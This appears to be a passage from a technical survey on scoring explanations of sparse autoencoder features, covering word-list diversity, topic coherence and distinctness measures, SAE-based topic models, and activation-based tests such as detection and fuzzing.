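Whether a low score is bad depends on what the researcher wants from a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) consider 23 candidate measures for finding "semantic" features, meaning features whose top tokens form a coherent cluster. One of these, String Overlap, is one minus the share of distinct words among a feature's top tokens, after lowercasing and removing punctuation. The three measures they kept include the average spelling similarity between the top ten tokens, and they count high similarity in a feature's favour. Their example of a good cluster is "http",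 "HTTP" and "https", which Wu and colleagues would regard as a superficial pattern.

One feature that passes Liu and Deng's test has the top tokens "freezer, refrigeration, ice, chilled, coldest, cold, refrigerated, frozen, freezing, Freezer". Nine of the ten are distinct when case is ignored, but they belong to only five word families. The topic is still clearer than in the "construct" list, so a higher diversity score after merging does not mean a clearer topic.

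### Scoring words by meaning

Su and colleagues point out that counts of words and n-grams capture only surface variation. Merging families goes slightly further, but it still treats "cold" and "chilled" as no more alike than "cold" and "journal". Embedding-based measures represent each word or text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so they can measure disparity as well as variety and balance.

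The most common measure of this kind is mean pairwise distance, which is the average of $1-k_{ij}$ over all pairs of words in the list. Here $k_{ij}$ is the similarity between words $i$ and $j$, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is instead an effective number of different items. One puts the similarities into an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$. These are never negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of the word shares in the entropy formula:

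$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

Five copies of "CSV" score 1, and ten words with no similarity to one another score 10. If words in the same family of the "construct" list have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of the seven families (0.3, 0.2 and five of 0.1). The Vendi score is then 6.3, the same effective number that merging families gave. With real embeddings the similarities lie between these extremes, so related words merge partially. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes this as the advantage over effective numbers based only on counts, which don't account for how alike the items are.

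The Vendi score can distinguish lists that have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose one list contains two unrelated words five times each. Of its 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. A list of ten different words in which every pair has a similarity of 0.44 has the same mean distance. The Vendi score is 2 for the first list and 6 for the second.

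Su and colleagues tested 21 diversity measures and advise against mean pairwise distance. They built sets of 10,000 items whose variety, balance or disparity increased in known steps, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. With Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half that with simulated data. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 and graph entropy, the best measure, averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect ordering. These rankings may not hold for lists of ten words, but the arithmetic above is a reason to prefer the Vendi score to mean pairwise distance there too.

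Any embedding-based score also depends on which embedding is used. Liu and Deng publish the mean cosine similarity of each feature's top ten tokens, using the model's own token embeddings. It is 0.42 for the "freezer" list, which contains words about cold, and 0.36 for another feature's list, which consists mostly of "your" in various spellings and its equivalents in languages such as Thai and Lithuanian. The mean pairwise distances are therefore 0.58 and 0.64, so the "your" list counts as more diverse than the "freezer" list. An embedding model trained to place translations close together would probably reverse the order.

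A more basic problem with rewarding disparity is that words that share a topic tend to have similar embeddings, so a list loses disparity as it becomes more topical. Liu and Deng use mean cosine similarity, which is one minus the mean pairwise distance, as evidence that a feature's tokens belong together.

### How the format decides the score

The table compares the measures on lists from the three papers. Each span counts as one entry, except in the "again" row, which uses only the last words. The effective numbers come from the entropy after merging word families.

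| List | Entries | Distinct share, ignoring case | Distinct share, families merged | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CSV" (N2G) | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Final Fant" (N2G) | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "again" (TopAct) | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Ba" (vocabulary) | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "mathematical" (vocabulary) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "Jacobian" (vocabulary) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
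| "freezer" (vocabulary) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| "construct" (Wu and colleagues) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| "flower; hybrid; border" (Wu and colleagues) | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Wu and colleagues compare ten words from a vocabulary with five spans from a body of text. The type-token ratio of five spans can range from 0.2 to 1.0. A vocabulary list can't repeat an entry, so its ratio by exact form is 1.0 for every feature, including one that responds only to "CSV". If Wu and colleagues had reported average type-token ratios, their vocabulary-based method would have scored higher whether or not it had found any topics.

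For the same reason, the ratio cannot show whether the correction for common words is useful. Plain vocabulary projection would also score 1.0, and so would the rule as printed, even though it favours words unrelated to the feature. Merging word families reveals some differences between lists, but only those involving words that look alike.

Weighting each word by its score works better for vocabulary lists. In the earlier example, the first word has a probability of 0.6 and each of the other nine has 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities have an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the effective number of words is about two instead of ten. Liu and Deng calculate an entropy of this kind from the scores of a feature's top 100 tokens, but they treat a low value as better.

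### Random words and list length

Ten words picked at random from a vocabulary, without repeats, score exactly 1.0 by exact form. Allowing repeats hardly changes the score. With 10,000 equally likely words, the 45 pairs in a list give an expected 0.0045 matches, so the average score is above 0.999. Merging word families would rarely lower the score by much, and an embedding-based measure would also give a high score, because random words are seldom closely related.

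Random words therefore score higher than the "freezer" list on nearly every measure, although they have no topic. The gardening list has the same score as random words before and after merging, so its score is no evidence that the list is about gardening. A diversity measure can detect repetition in an explanation but not whether the explanation is good. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) addresses the same limitation in another setting by adding a separate quality score for each item.

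The distinct share also tends to fall as the number of entries grows. If a feature's activating words come evenly from a pool of 20, the average distinct share is 0.90 for five draws, 0.80 for ten and 0.37 for fifty. The lowest possible score also falls, from 0.2 with five entries to 0.1 with ten. Comparing a score from five spans with one from ten words therefore introduces a difference unrelated to the features.

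Span length has a similar effect. If N2G cut every "again" span to its last word, the type-token ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.2. So N2G can look more repetitive than TopAct only because it removes the context words that made TopAct's spans look varied.

### Settings for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would use the same features and the same number of entries for every method, for example five spans against the top five words. It would take one word from each span, ideally the one where the activation peaks, so that surrounding words don't inflate the score. It would also clean every method's output the same way, by removing markers and leading spaces, ignoring case, and merging word families with one tool. The effective number is a better summary than the type-token ratio because it also reflects how evenly the entries are spread across words.

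Each score also needs a baseline from random material in the same format. For word lists, the baseline is random words from the same vocabulary. For spans, it is random spans from the same text, since some text, such as a collection of chatbot prompts, is already repetitive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) takes a comparable precaution by comparing the overlap among the texts it generates for a feature with the overlap among real texts that activate the same feature.

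*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) turns such a reference into a ratio by dividing the type-token ratio of text that a model writes under steering by the type-token ratio for the same prompts without steering. In one setting the result was 0.35, although a detector for repeated adjacent words had flagged nothing. The same calculation for explanations, with random words as the reference, would give the "construct" list about 0.7 after merging and the gardening list about 1.

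## Whether the words belong together and differ from feature to feature

Random words score as high on diversity as any explanation, so researchers need another measure to tell a topic from a random list. People who build topic models had the same problem with their lists of top words. They check each list for coherence (how well its words belong together) and the whole set of lists for distinctness (how few words the lists share).

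### Coherence from word counts

Most coherence measures assume that words on the same subject tend to occur in the same texts. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If $p(u)$ is the share of texts that contain the word $u$, and $p(u,v)$ is the share that contain both $u$ and $v$, then

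$$\mathrm{NPMI}(u,v)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}}{-\ln p(u,v)} .$$

Suppose "flower" and "hybrid" each occur in 1% of texts and 0.2% of texts contain both. Two unrelated words of that frequency would occur together in 0.01% of texts, so this pair is 20 times as common as expected by chance. The numerator of the NPMI is $\ln 20\approx 3.00$ and the denominator is $-\ln 0.002\approx 6.21$, which gives a score of about 0.48. Unrelated words score 0, words that only occur together score 1, and words that never occur together score −1. Without the denominator, a rare pair could reach much higher values than a common one.

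The coherence of a list is the average score over all pairs of its words, and ten words form 45 pairs. Coherence separates the gardening list from a real topic, which diversity could not do. Suppose "flower", "hybrid", "border" and "divide" all score 0.48 with one another, and the other six words are unrelated to each other or to these four. Only 6 of the 45 pairs then contribute, so the coherence is 0.06.

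Coherence fails in the opposite case, when a list repeats one word or its variants. A word's NPMI with itself is 1, so the explanation that repeats "CSV" five times would be perfectly coherent. Variants also raise the score, since "detect" and "detected" probably occur together more often than by chance. A high coherence score is therefore evidence of a topic only if the list also has several word families.

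### An indirect measure, C_v

Some words belong to the same topic but rarely occur together. Few texts use both "colour" and "color", for example, yet both spellings occur alongside "paint" and "red". The measure C_v, which Röder, Both and Hinneburg proposed in 2015, handles such pairs by comparing each word's relations to the whole list. Ding, Rapaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Embeddings for Topic Coherence*, describe it as the default in common software. It has three steps:

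1. Slide a window of 110 words across Wikipedia and count how many windows contain each word and each pair.
2. Give each word $w_i$ a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ made up of its NPMI with every word in the list, including itself.
3. Take the cosine between each word's vector and the sum of all the vectors, and average the results:

$$C_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_j\Big).$$

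With the cosine, a C_v of 0.8 can come from a good topic or from words that never occur together, because the vectors are similar in both cases. If ten words never occur together, each vector has a 1 for the word itself and nine entries of −1, the sum of the vectors has −8 in every position, and C_v is 0.80. Ten unrelated words, with an NPMI of 0 for every pair, get only 0.32, and ten words with an NPMI of 0.48 for every pair get 0.96.

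This would explain a pattern in published results. *GINopic* (Adhya and Sanyal, 2024) compared 12 topic models on question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, which averaged about five words after cleaning. In texts that short, most pairs of words never appear together. The model with the lowest NPMI (−0.451) had the highest C_v (0.558), and the model with the second-lowest NPMI had the second-highest C_v. Adhya and Sanyal mention that C_v has "known issues".

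Reports also use the name C_v inconsistently. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) gives the formula for average NPMI but calls it C_v, so readers have to check the formula before comparing scores. *vMF Sentence LDA* (October 2026), a topic-model paper, reports both measures, which is safer.

### The reference corpus and the window

The NPMI of two words depends on the collection of texts used to compute it, called the reference corpus. In a gardening magazine, "flower" and "border" might each occur in half the articles and together in a quarter. Chance alone would produce that overlap, so their NPMI is 0, although the same pair could score 0.48 in a general encyclopedia. NPMI therefore fails to detect a topic when the whole reference corpus is about that topic.

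The opposite error could occur with the chatbot prompts that Wu and colleagues used, where "provide" and "step" would score highly and a template would look like a topic. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) recommends a large external corpus such as Wikipedia, partly to reduce bias from the training texts. *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018) also gives independence from the texts under study as the reason for using one. But Wikipedia isn't ideal for language-model features, because it contains little computer code or casual chat, and a feature's top tokens may be fragments such as "Fant", for which word counts mean little.

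Window size matters as much. *Conversational Structure Aware and Context Sensitive Topic Model for Online Discussions* (2020) lists four coherence measures with windows of 5, 10, 70 and 110 words. *Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* (Costello and Reformat, 2023) found that the window varies even for NPMI alone, with one well-known paper counting co-occurrences within 20 words and another within whole documents.

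Suppose the pair that scored 0.48 was counted in whole articles. In ten-word windows, each word might occur 0.02% of the time and the pair 0.00004% of the time. The pair would then occur ten times as often as expected by chance, giving an NPMI of 0.16. Short windows tend to give higher scores to words from the same phrase, while whole documents give higher scores to words from the same subject, so a test for topics should use long windows or whole documents.

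### A feature with two meanings

Even a list of well-chosen words can have low coherence if the feature responds to two unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. An accurate list might have five words from Greek philosophy and five from Californian geography. The ten words would all be different, so the list would get the highest possible diversity score.

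Coherence would be much lower for a feature whose ten words came from two subjects, five from each. Of the 45 pairs, 20 would fall within one subject and 25 would cross between the two. If pairs within a subject score 0.48 and pairs across subjects score 0, the average is 0.21. A single loose topic in which every pair scores 0.21 has the same average, so distinguishing it from two clear subjects requires the table of all 45 scores, where two subjects appear as two separate blocks of high values.

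### Distinctness between explanations

The word lists also have to be compared across features, because a method could return the same coherent list for every feature. This has happened with topic models. When Girrbach and Akata fitted one called FASTopic to tweets, using 50 topics, the measured distance between the topics was 0.00, meaning they were practically identical. A language model still rated the coherence of their words at 61 out of 100.

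The simplest measure of distinctness, topic diversity, is the share of different words among all the words in all the lists:

$$\mathrm{TD}=\frac{|U|}{K\,N} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of lists, $N$ is the number of words in each, and $U$ is the set of different words across all of them. Two lists of ten that share one word have 19 different words, so their topic diversity is 0.95.

Topic diversity doesn't depend on where the shared word ranks. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does, since it compares two ranked lists at every depth and gives the top ranks more weight. If $S_d$ and $T_d$ are the first $d$ words of the two lists, one way to write it for lists of $N$ words is

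$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{N}p^{\,d-1}\,|S_d\cap T_d|/d}{\sum_{d=1}^{N}p^{\,d-1}} .$$

The constant $p$ sets how quickly the weight declines. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) uses ten words and $p=0.9$. With those settings, two lists that share only their first word have an RBO of 0.36, and two that share only their tenth word have an RBO of 0.006.

Inverted RBO is one minus the average RBO over all pairs of lists, so 0 means identical lists and 1 means no shared words. *Pre-training is a Hot Topic* (2020) uses it to compare topic models. In practice the values cluster near 1. The values Costello and Reformat report are all between 0.979 and 0.997, and they prefer topic diversity because it varies more.

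Some papers multiply average coherence by topic diversity and call the product topic quality. On *New York Times* articles, Costello and Reformat's model had a coherence of 0.24 and a diversity of 0.32, which gives a product of about 0.08. The model they compared it with had 0.18 and 0.22, or about 0.04. Multiplying makes sense where one measure tends to fall as the other rises, and *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) describes their relationship as inverse. But the product is misleading when coherence is negative. With a coherence of −0.1, raising diversity from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.01 to −0.09, so the more diverse set scores worse.

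### Why these measures fail on large dictionaries

Topic models usually have between 20 and a few hundred topics, while the SAE of Wu and colleagues has 65,536 features. Listing ten words for each feature gives 655,360 entries. If the words come from a vocabulary of 32,000, neither topic diversity nor topic quality can exceed 32,000/655,360, or about 0.049, even if every list is perfectly coherent.

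Dividing by this maximum would not help, because almost any set of lists reaches it. Suppose half the features had the same ten words and the other half had random words. The random half would use nearly the whole vocabulary, so topic diversity would still be 0.049.

Inverted RBO has the same weakness for a different reason. It averages over all pairs of features, and a dictionary of this size has about 2.1 billion pairs. If every feature had one exact duplicate, each would match only one of the 65,535 others, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.999985.

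Measuring topic diversity on a random sample of features can reveal when many features share the same words. For 100 features with words chosen at random, topic diversity would be about 0.98. If half the dictionary shared the same word list, it would drop to about 0.51. But a sample of 100 would hardly ever contain both members of a duplicate pair, so finding such pairs requires comparing each feature with its closest match in the whole dictionary.

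### Mixed and redundant features

Shared words are also only indirect evidence that two features do the same thing. Zhang and Wang compare the features themselves. They argue that a dictionary should consist of "atomic interpretable units", with one concept for each feature and one feature for each concept. The first condition rules out polysemantic features, which mix concepts, such as the one for Socrates and Los Angeles, and the second rules out redundant features.

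They tested both conditions on more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to dominant features, which make up the largest share of total activation. Ordinary averages count every feature equally, even though the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of the activation on an input.

In one test for mixed features, a language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature. Another model was given the explanation and three texts, on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and had to rank the texts by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Ranking avoids a flaw in simpler tests that check whether a feature is active on randomly chosen text. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, a random sample may include neither, because both are rare, and an explanation that mentions only Socrates would then look perfect.

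The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small overall. It was largest, at 5.9 and 5.1 points, in two kinds of SAE that cap the number of active features, and it was not significant in two other kinds.

A wrong order can also mean that the explanation was too short to mention a second meaning. Zhang and Wang asked for longer explanations on 28 SAEs, and the gap remained. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data whose concepts they knew, so no language model had to judge the result. Dominant features were again less often active for only one concept. These checks make it likely that dominant features really are slightly more mixed.

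The difference in redundancy was clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some redundant features are active on different tokens, which the paper calls feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Yet the cosine similarity between their decoder directions is 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same test word more likely.

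Such a pair of features would look distinct or redundant depending on how a researcher explained it. Explanations from text would list "the" for one feature and possessives for the other, with no words in common. Vocabulary projection would probably return two similar lists, because it starts from the decoder directions. The SAE of Wu and colleagues could hardly contain such pairs, because it uses the same direction to detect and rebuild each feature. Most other SAEs use separate directions, so researchers need to measure distinctness on both kinds of explanation.

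### Building topics out of features

Girrbach and Akata turn features into topics to which the standard measures apply, instead of scoring each feature's list directly. Their method, SAE-TM, treats each feature of an SAE for document embeddings as a "topic atom", a small piece of a topic. It then learns which words go with each atom and merges the atoms into as many topics as the user wants.

The words come from a table $B$ in which $B_{k,w}$ is the probability that feature $k$ produces word $w$. If $\theta_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total activation for a document, the probability of the document's words is

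$$P(D)=\prod_{w\in D}\Big[\pi\,P_0(w)+(1-\pi)\sum_k B_{k,w}\,\theta_k\Big].$$

Here $P_0$ is a background distribution that gives each word its general frequency, and $\pi$ is the background's weight, which Girrbach and Akata set to 0.3. Training adjusts $B$ to make the observed words as probable as possible. The table therefore comes from texts in which the features were active, unlike the word lists of Wu and colleagues.

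The background keeps common words out of the table because it already accounts for them. Suppose a common word has a background probability of 0.05 and a rare one has 0.0001, and the features could give either word a probability of 0.01. For the common word, this raises the bracketed term from 0.015 to 0.022, a gain in log probability of 0.38. For the rare word, the term rises from 0.00003 to 0.00703, a gain of 5.5. A feature's probabilities must sum to one, so training mostly assigns them to words that the background can't predict.

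A second correction multiplies each word's contribution to the training objective by its inverse document frequency (the IDF in TF-IDF), divided by the largest such value in the vocabulary. If the rarest word in a collection of 10,000 documents occurs in ten of them, a word that occurs in half of them gets a weight of 0.10. Girrbach and Akata also remove function words such as "the", reduce words to their dictionary forms and keep only the 5,000 most frequent words.

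The test covered background weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Topics became steadily more distinct as the weight rose. With 50 topics, the language model's coherence rating was 78 at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 but fell to 70 at 0.9. The test did not include a weight of zero, so it doesn't show how much using a background helps.

To merge features, the method averages the embeddings of each feature's most probable words, weighted by probability, and groups the results with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The merged topic's word distribution is an average over its features that gives more weight to more active ones. Redundant features should usually end up in the same topic. But merging can't repair a feature with two meanings. Its average embedding lies between the two subjects, and whichever topic it joins will receive both sets of words.

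Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight other topic models on five text collections. A language model, Phi-4, judged coherence in two ways, by finding an intruder among six words and by rating the top 20 words from 0 to 100. They measured distinctness with word mover's distance, the average distance the word embeddings of one topic must move to become those of another. The table gives averages for SAE-TM and its three closest competitors.

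| Model | Topics | Intruders found (%) | Coherence rating | Word mover's distance | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 50 | 54.3 | 77.3 | 3.67 | 0.73 |
| TSCTM | 50 | 44.6 | 69.8 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| CombinedTM | 50 | 40.9 | 70.2 | 3.24 | 0.64 |
| AVITM | 50 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 3.36 | 0.62 |
| SAE-TM | 500 | 40.5 | 71.2 | 3.57 | 0.28 |
| TSCTM | 500 | 21.7 | 17.7 | 3.70 | 0.39 |
| CombinedTM | 500 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 3.24 | 0.23 |
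| AVITM | 500 | 31.1 | 59.6 | 3.13 | 0.14 |

SAE-TM has the most coherent topics on average, and its lead in the coherence rating grows with the number of topics. Part of its advantage over CombinedTM comes from the tweets, where CombinedTM's 50 topics were nearly identical and its intruder score was at chance. Without the tweets, SAE-TM still leads in intruder score at 50 topics, with 54.0% against 46.9%. However, CombinedTM was better at intruder detection on one collection of newsgroup posts with 200 or more topics.

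The results for distinctness depend on the measure. SAE-TM ranks second in word mover's distance but only fourth or fifth of nine in topic diversity. Girrbach and Akata prefer word mover's distance because topic diversity falls as topics are added, which they call "mathematically inevitable". With 500 topics of 20 words and a vocabulary of 5,000, topic diversity can't exceed 0.5. Random lists would score about 0.91 with 50 topics and 0.43 with 500. SAE-TM reaches 80% of the random score with 50 topics and 64% with 500, so its topics share more words as their number grows, even after allowing for the limited vocabulary.

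On three image collections, where the words came from written captions, the method's words differed less from feature to feature than those of several competitors. Girrbach and Akata suggest that some features represent things that are hard to put into words, and that these features get matched with frequent words instead. If so, frequency bias can return for such features despite both corrections.

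Coherent topics may also fit their documents poorly. When Phi-4 was given a document and a topic that SAE-TM had marked as active in it, it judged the topic relevant only 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the best competing model. All these scores are for topics made by merging a dictionary of 3,072 features into at most 500 topics, so they don't show that single features have coherent word lists.

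### Replacing words with tested labels

Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, also build topics from SAE features, but their method, MonoTM, describes each topic with a list of short feature labels instead of a list of words. They argue that top words are hard to turn into a clear meaning and that analysts want something between single documents and broad themes.

MonoTM first tests every label. One language model writes a label of about four to ten words from ten documents on which the feature is most active, ten with typical activation and ten where it is inactive. Another model is given only the label and a new document, and predicts whether the feature is active. It does this for 30 active and 30 inactive documents. MonoTM keeps the label if the F1 score is at least 0.8. A model that always predicted "active" would score 0.67, so the threshold excludes labels that fit every document.

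The method then has three stages:

1. Fit LDA to the documents, with all the SAE's features in place of words, to find each document's mix of topics.
2. Keep only features with tested labels, and multiply their activations by their F1 scores.
3. Hold the mixes fixed and find the labelled features that best characterise each topic.

Joh and Yu separate the stages because features that are easy to label are not necessarily the most useful for finding topics. When they raised the number of features that could be active in a newsgroup post from 8 to 32, the share of the dictionary with good labels fell from 35% to 14%. But the topics matched the actual newsgroups better, with F1 rising from 0.56 to 0.66. Removing the features without good labels generally made the match worse, which suggests that a feature can carry information about a topic even if nobody can write a good explanation for it.

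They don't report NPMI, C_v or topic diversity, because these measures need word lists, and making those would mean turning the labels back into the keywords that MonoTM is meant to replace. Instead, they compare MonoTM's topic mixes with categories that people assigned. MonoTM's F1 was 0.68 on newsgroup posts, against 0.58 for the best competitor, and 0.58 on scientific abstracts, against 0.55. On Reuters news, ordinary LDA on words did better when every decision counted equally, at 0.34 against 0.32. These figures come from the first stage, so they don't measure the quality of the labels.

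Joh and Yu support the labels mainly with examples. Naming one newsgroup topic from its top words gives "Gun rights", while MonoTM gives "American culture wars". They prefer the second name because the posts also discuss sexuality, morality and civil liberties. In another example, a language model's free-form description is also too narrow, calling a topic "Ecuador oil crisis" where MonoTM gives "OPEC oil market". The broader names are plausible, but a few examples can't show that labels are generally better than words.

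Joh and Yu also checked whether the labels that failed the test would have added anything. They took features that lacked good labels but were strongly associated with a topic, and compared their activity across documents with the activity of labelled features in the same topic. Most had a fairly close match in the newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts. The matches were weaker in Reuters, but 71% of the excluded features there seemed to concern format, style or numbers. The same comparison could replace topic diversity as a measure when explanations are labels, since it would reveal when two features track one subject under different names.

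## Measuring topical coverage

A set of words may be varied, coherent and distinct but still not match a feature, so researchers also compare the stated topic with the feature's activity on text. They can measure what share of the passages that activate the feature are about the topic, and what share of the passages about the topic activate the feature.

The share of a feature's active passages that fit its label can be very different from the share of the topic's passages on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature labelled "gardening" is active on 1,000 passages in a collection, and 900 of them are about gardening. If the collection contains 9,000 gardening passages, the label fits 90% of the passages on which the feature is active, but the feature is active on only 10% of the gardening passages. Someone using the feature to find gardening passages would miss the other 8,100.

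### Detection and fuzzing

The earliest automatic test, by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, has a language model read an explanation and predict the activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Predicting every token is expensive. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI estimated the cost of automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

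Paulo and colleagues simplified the task by testing only whether an explanation separates active passages from inactive ones. In their detection test, a judge model receives the explanation and five passages, and picks out those that should activate the feature. One of their examples is an explanation about American football positions, especially the tight end. The judge should accept a sentence about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

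The fuzzing test works on single tokens. Every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are correct.

Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can show whether a label describes a word or its surroundings. Suppose a feature is active on the word "border", but only in gardening articles. The label "gardening" would score well on detection because every active passage is about gardening, but badly on fuzzing because it gives no reason to pick "border" over "soil". The label "the word 'border'" would score well on fuzzing. The two scores usually agree, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across 600 features, so a large gap between them is worth investigating.

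For one set of Gemma 2 9B features, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both, and the features of an untrained SAE scored 0.55 and 0.54.

### Testing weak activations too

Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation on 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Testing only the strongest activations would overstate the accuracy of narrow explanations. Suppose the strongest tenth of a feature's passages all contain "border", while the rest are gardening passages without the word. An explanation that names only the word would match every passage in the strongest tenth, and if it matched none of the inactive passages, its accuracy would be 1.0. Over the whole range, it would match only 10 of the 100 active passages, and its accuracy would be 0.55.

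The choice of passages also matters when writing explanations. For one feature, a model given only the passages that activated it most strongly described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, in physical, chemical or digital settings. A model given randomly chosen active passages also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the first explanation scored 0.80 at fuzzing and 0.74 at detection, while the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. The passages printed for this feature also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the footballer's name Buffon, so the feature probably responds to the letters "buff" rather than to the concept suggested by the strongest passages.

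Random sampling can also fail. For another feature, it produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 at detection. The strongest passages produced a description of food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 over the whole range. On average, random sampling was slightly better, with a median detection score of 0.74 against 0.72. The choice of test passages matters more, because testing on only the strongest passages would have hidden even this difference.

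### Balancing broad and narrow labels

A label broad enough to match every passage accounts for all of a feature's activity, so a useful score must also penalise wrong matches. Wang and colleagues use the score

$$I=\frac{2\,r^{+}r^{-}}{r^{+}+r^{-}} ,$$

where $r^{+}$ is the share of active passages that the label matches and $r^{-}$ is the share of inactive passages that it rejects. If both are zero, the score is zero. This is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which stays low when either share is low.

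In their test, a judge model is given a fixed label and eight passages of 128 tokens each, four active and four inactive. Suppose the feature is active on passages about growing roses. The label "plants" might match all four active passages but also three inactive ones about forests, vegetables and houseplants. "Pruning roses" might match only two active passages and "rose care" three, with neither matching any inactive ones. The table compares $I$ with accuracy and with F1, the measure used for N2G and MonoTM.

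| Label | $r^{+}$ | $r^{-}$ | Accuracy | F1 | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Too broad ("plants") | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Too narrow ("pruning roses") | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| About right ("rose care") | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The label "plants" scores higher than "pruning roses" on F1 but lower on the balanced score. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so wrong matches lower a broad label's score less. A researcher who worries about vague labels should prefer the balanced score.

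A single feature's score is rough because it is based on only eight passages. Changing one judgement moves $r^{+}$ or $r^{-}$ by 0.25. A judge that tossed a coin for each passage would score about 0.43 on average, so the "plants" label is no better than guessing by this measure. Wang and colleagues average scores over 1,000 features for each type of SAE, which makes their comparisons between types much more reliable than any single score.

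### Choosing harder negatives

Both detection and the balanced score depend on the choice of inactive passages. If the four inactive passages had been about football, tax, cooking and software, the "plants" label would have scored 1.0.

Using random text for the inactive passages usually makes the test easy. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so a random sample of inactive passages covers very different subjects and seldom contains the activating word. Such a sample can't show whether a feature responds to "border" everywhere or only in gardening articles, so the labels "border", "gardening" and "borders in gardens" could all score perfectly.

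*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives a real example. Bills and colleagues had found a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. The OpenAI team found that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

A harder test uses inactive passages chosen for their close similarity to the active ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use this test in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* and report that such passages reveal biases in existing explanation methods. They also write explanations in separate components and refine them step by step through a tree of alternatives. Separate components should help when a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, because a single phrase covering both would be extremely broad.

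Paulo and colleagues suggest using features with similar directions to find counterexamples to an explanation. If a feature for roses is labeled "plants", for example, a good test of the label would be a passage that activates a similar feature for vegetable growing but not the rose feature.

Counterexamples can also separate a word from its topic by keeping one and changing the other. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) build such tests by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to help search for counterexamples.

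### Whether the feature covers its topic

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave open how much of a topic activates the feature. A few inactive passages can expose a gap, but they don't measure its size. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* approaches this through sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its known activating examples. The method has three steps:

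1. Collect 15 snippets that activate the feature, ten of them from its strongest activations. Each includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new snippets that keep what the examples share and vary in the same ways.
3. Run ten new snippets through the model and count how many activate the feature.

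The method leaves out written explanations so that a poor label can't lower a feature's score. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

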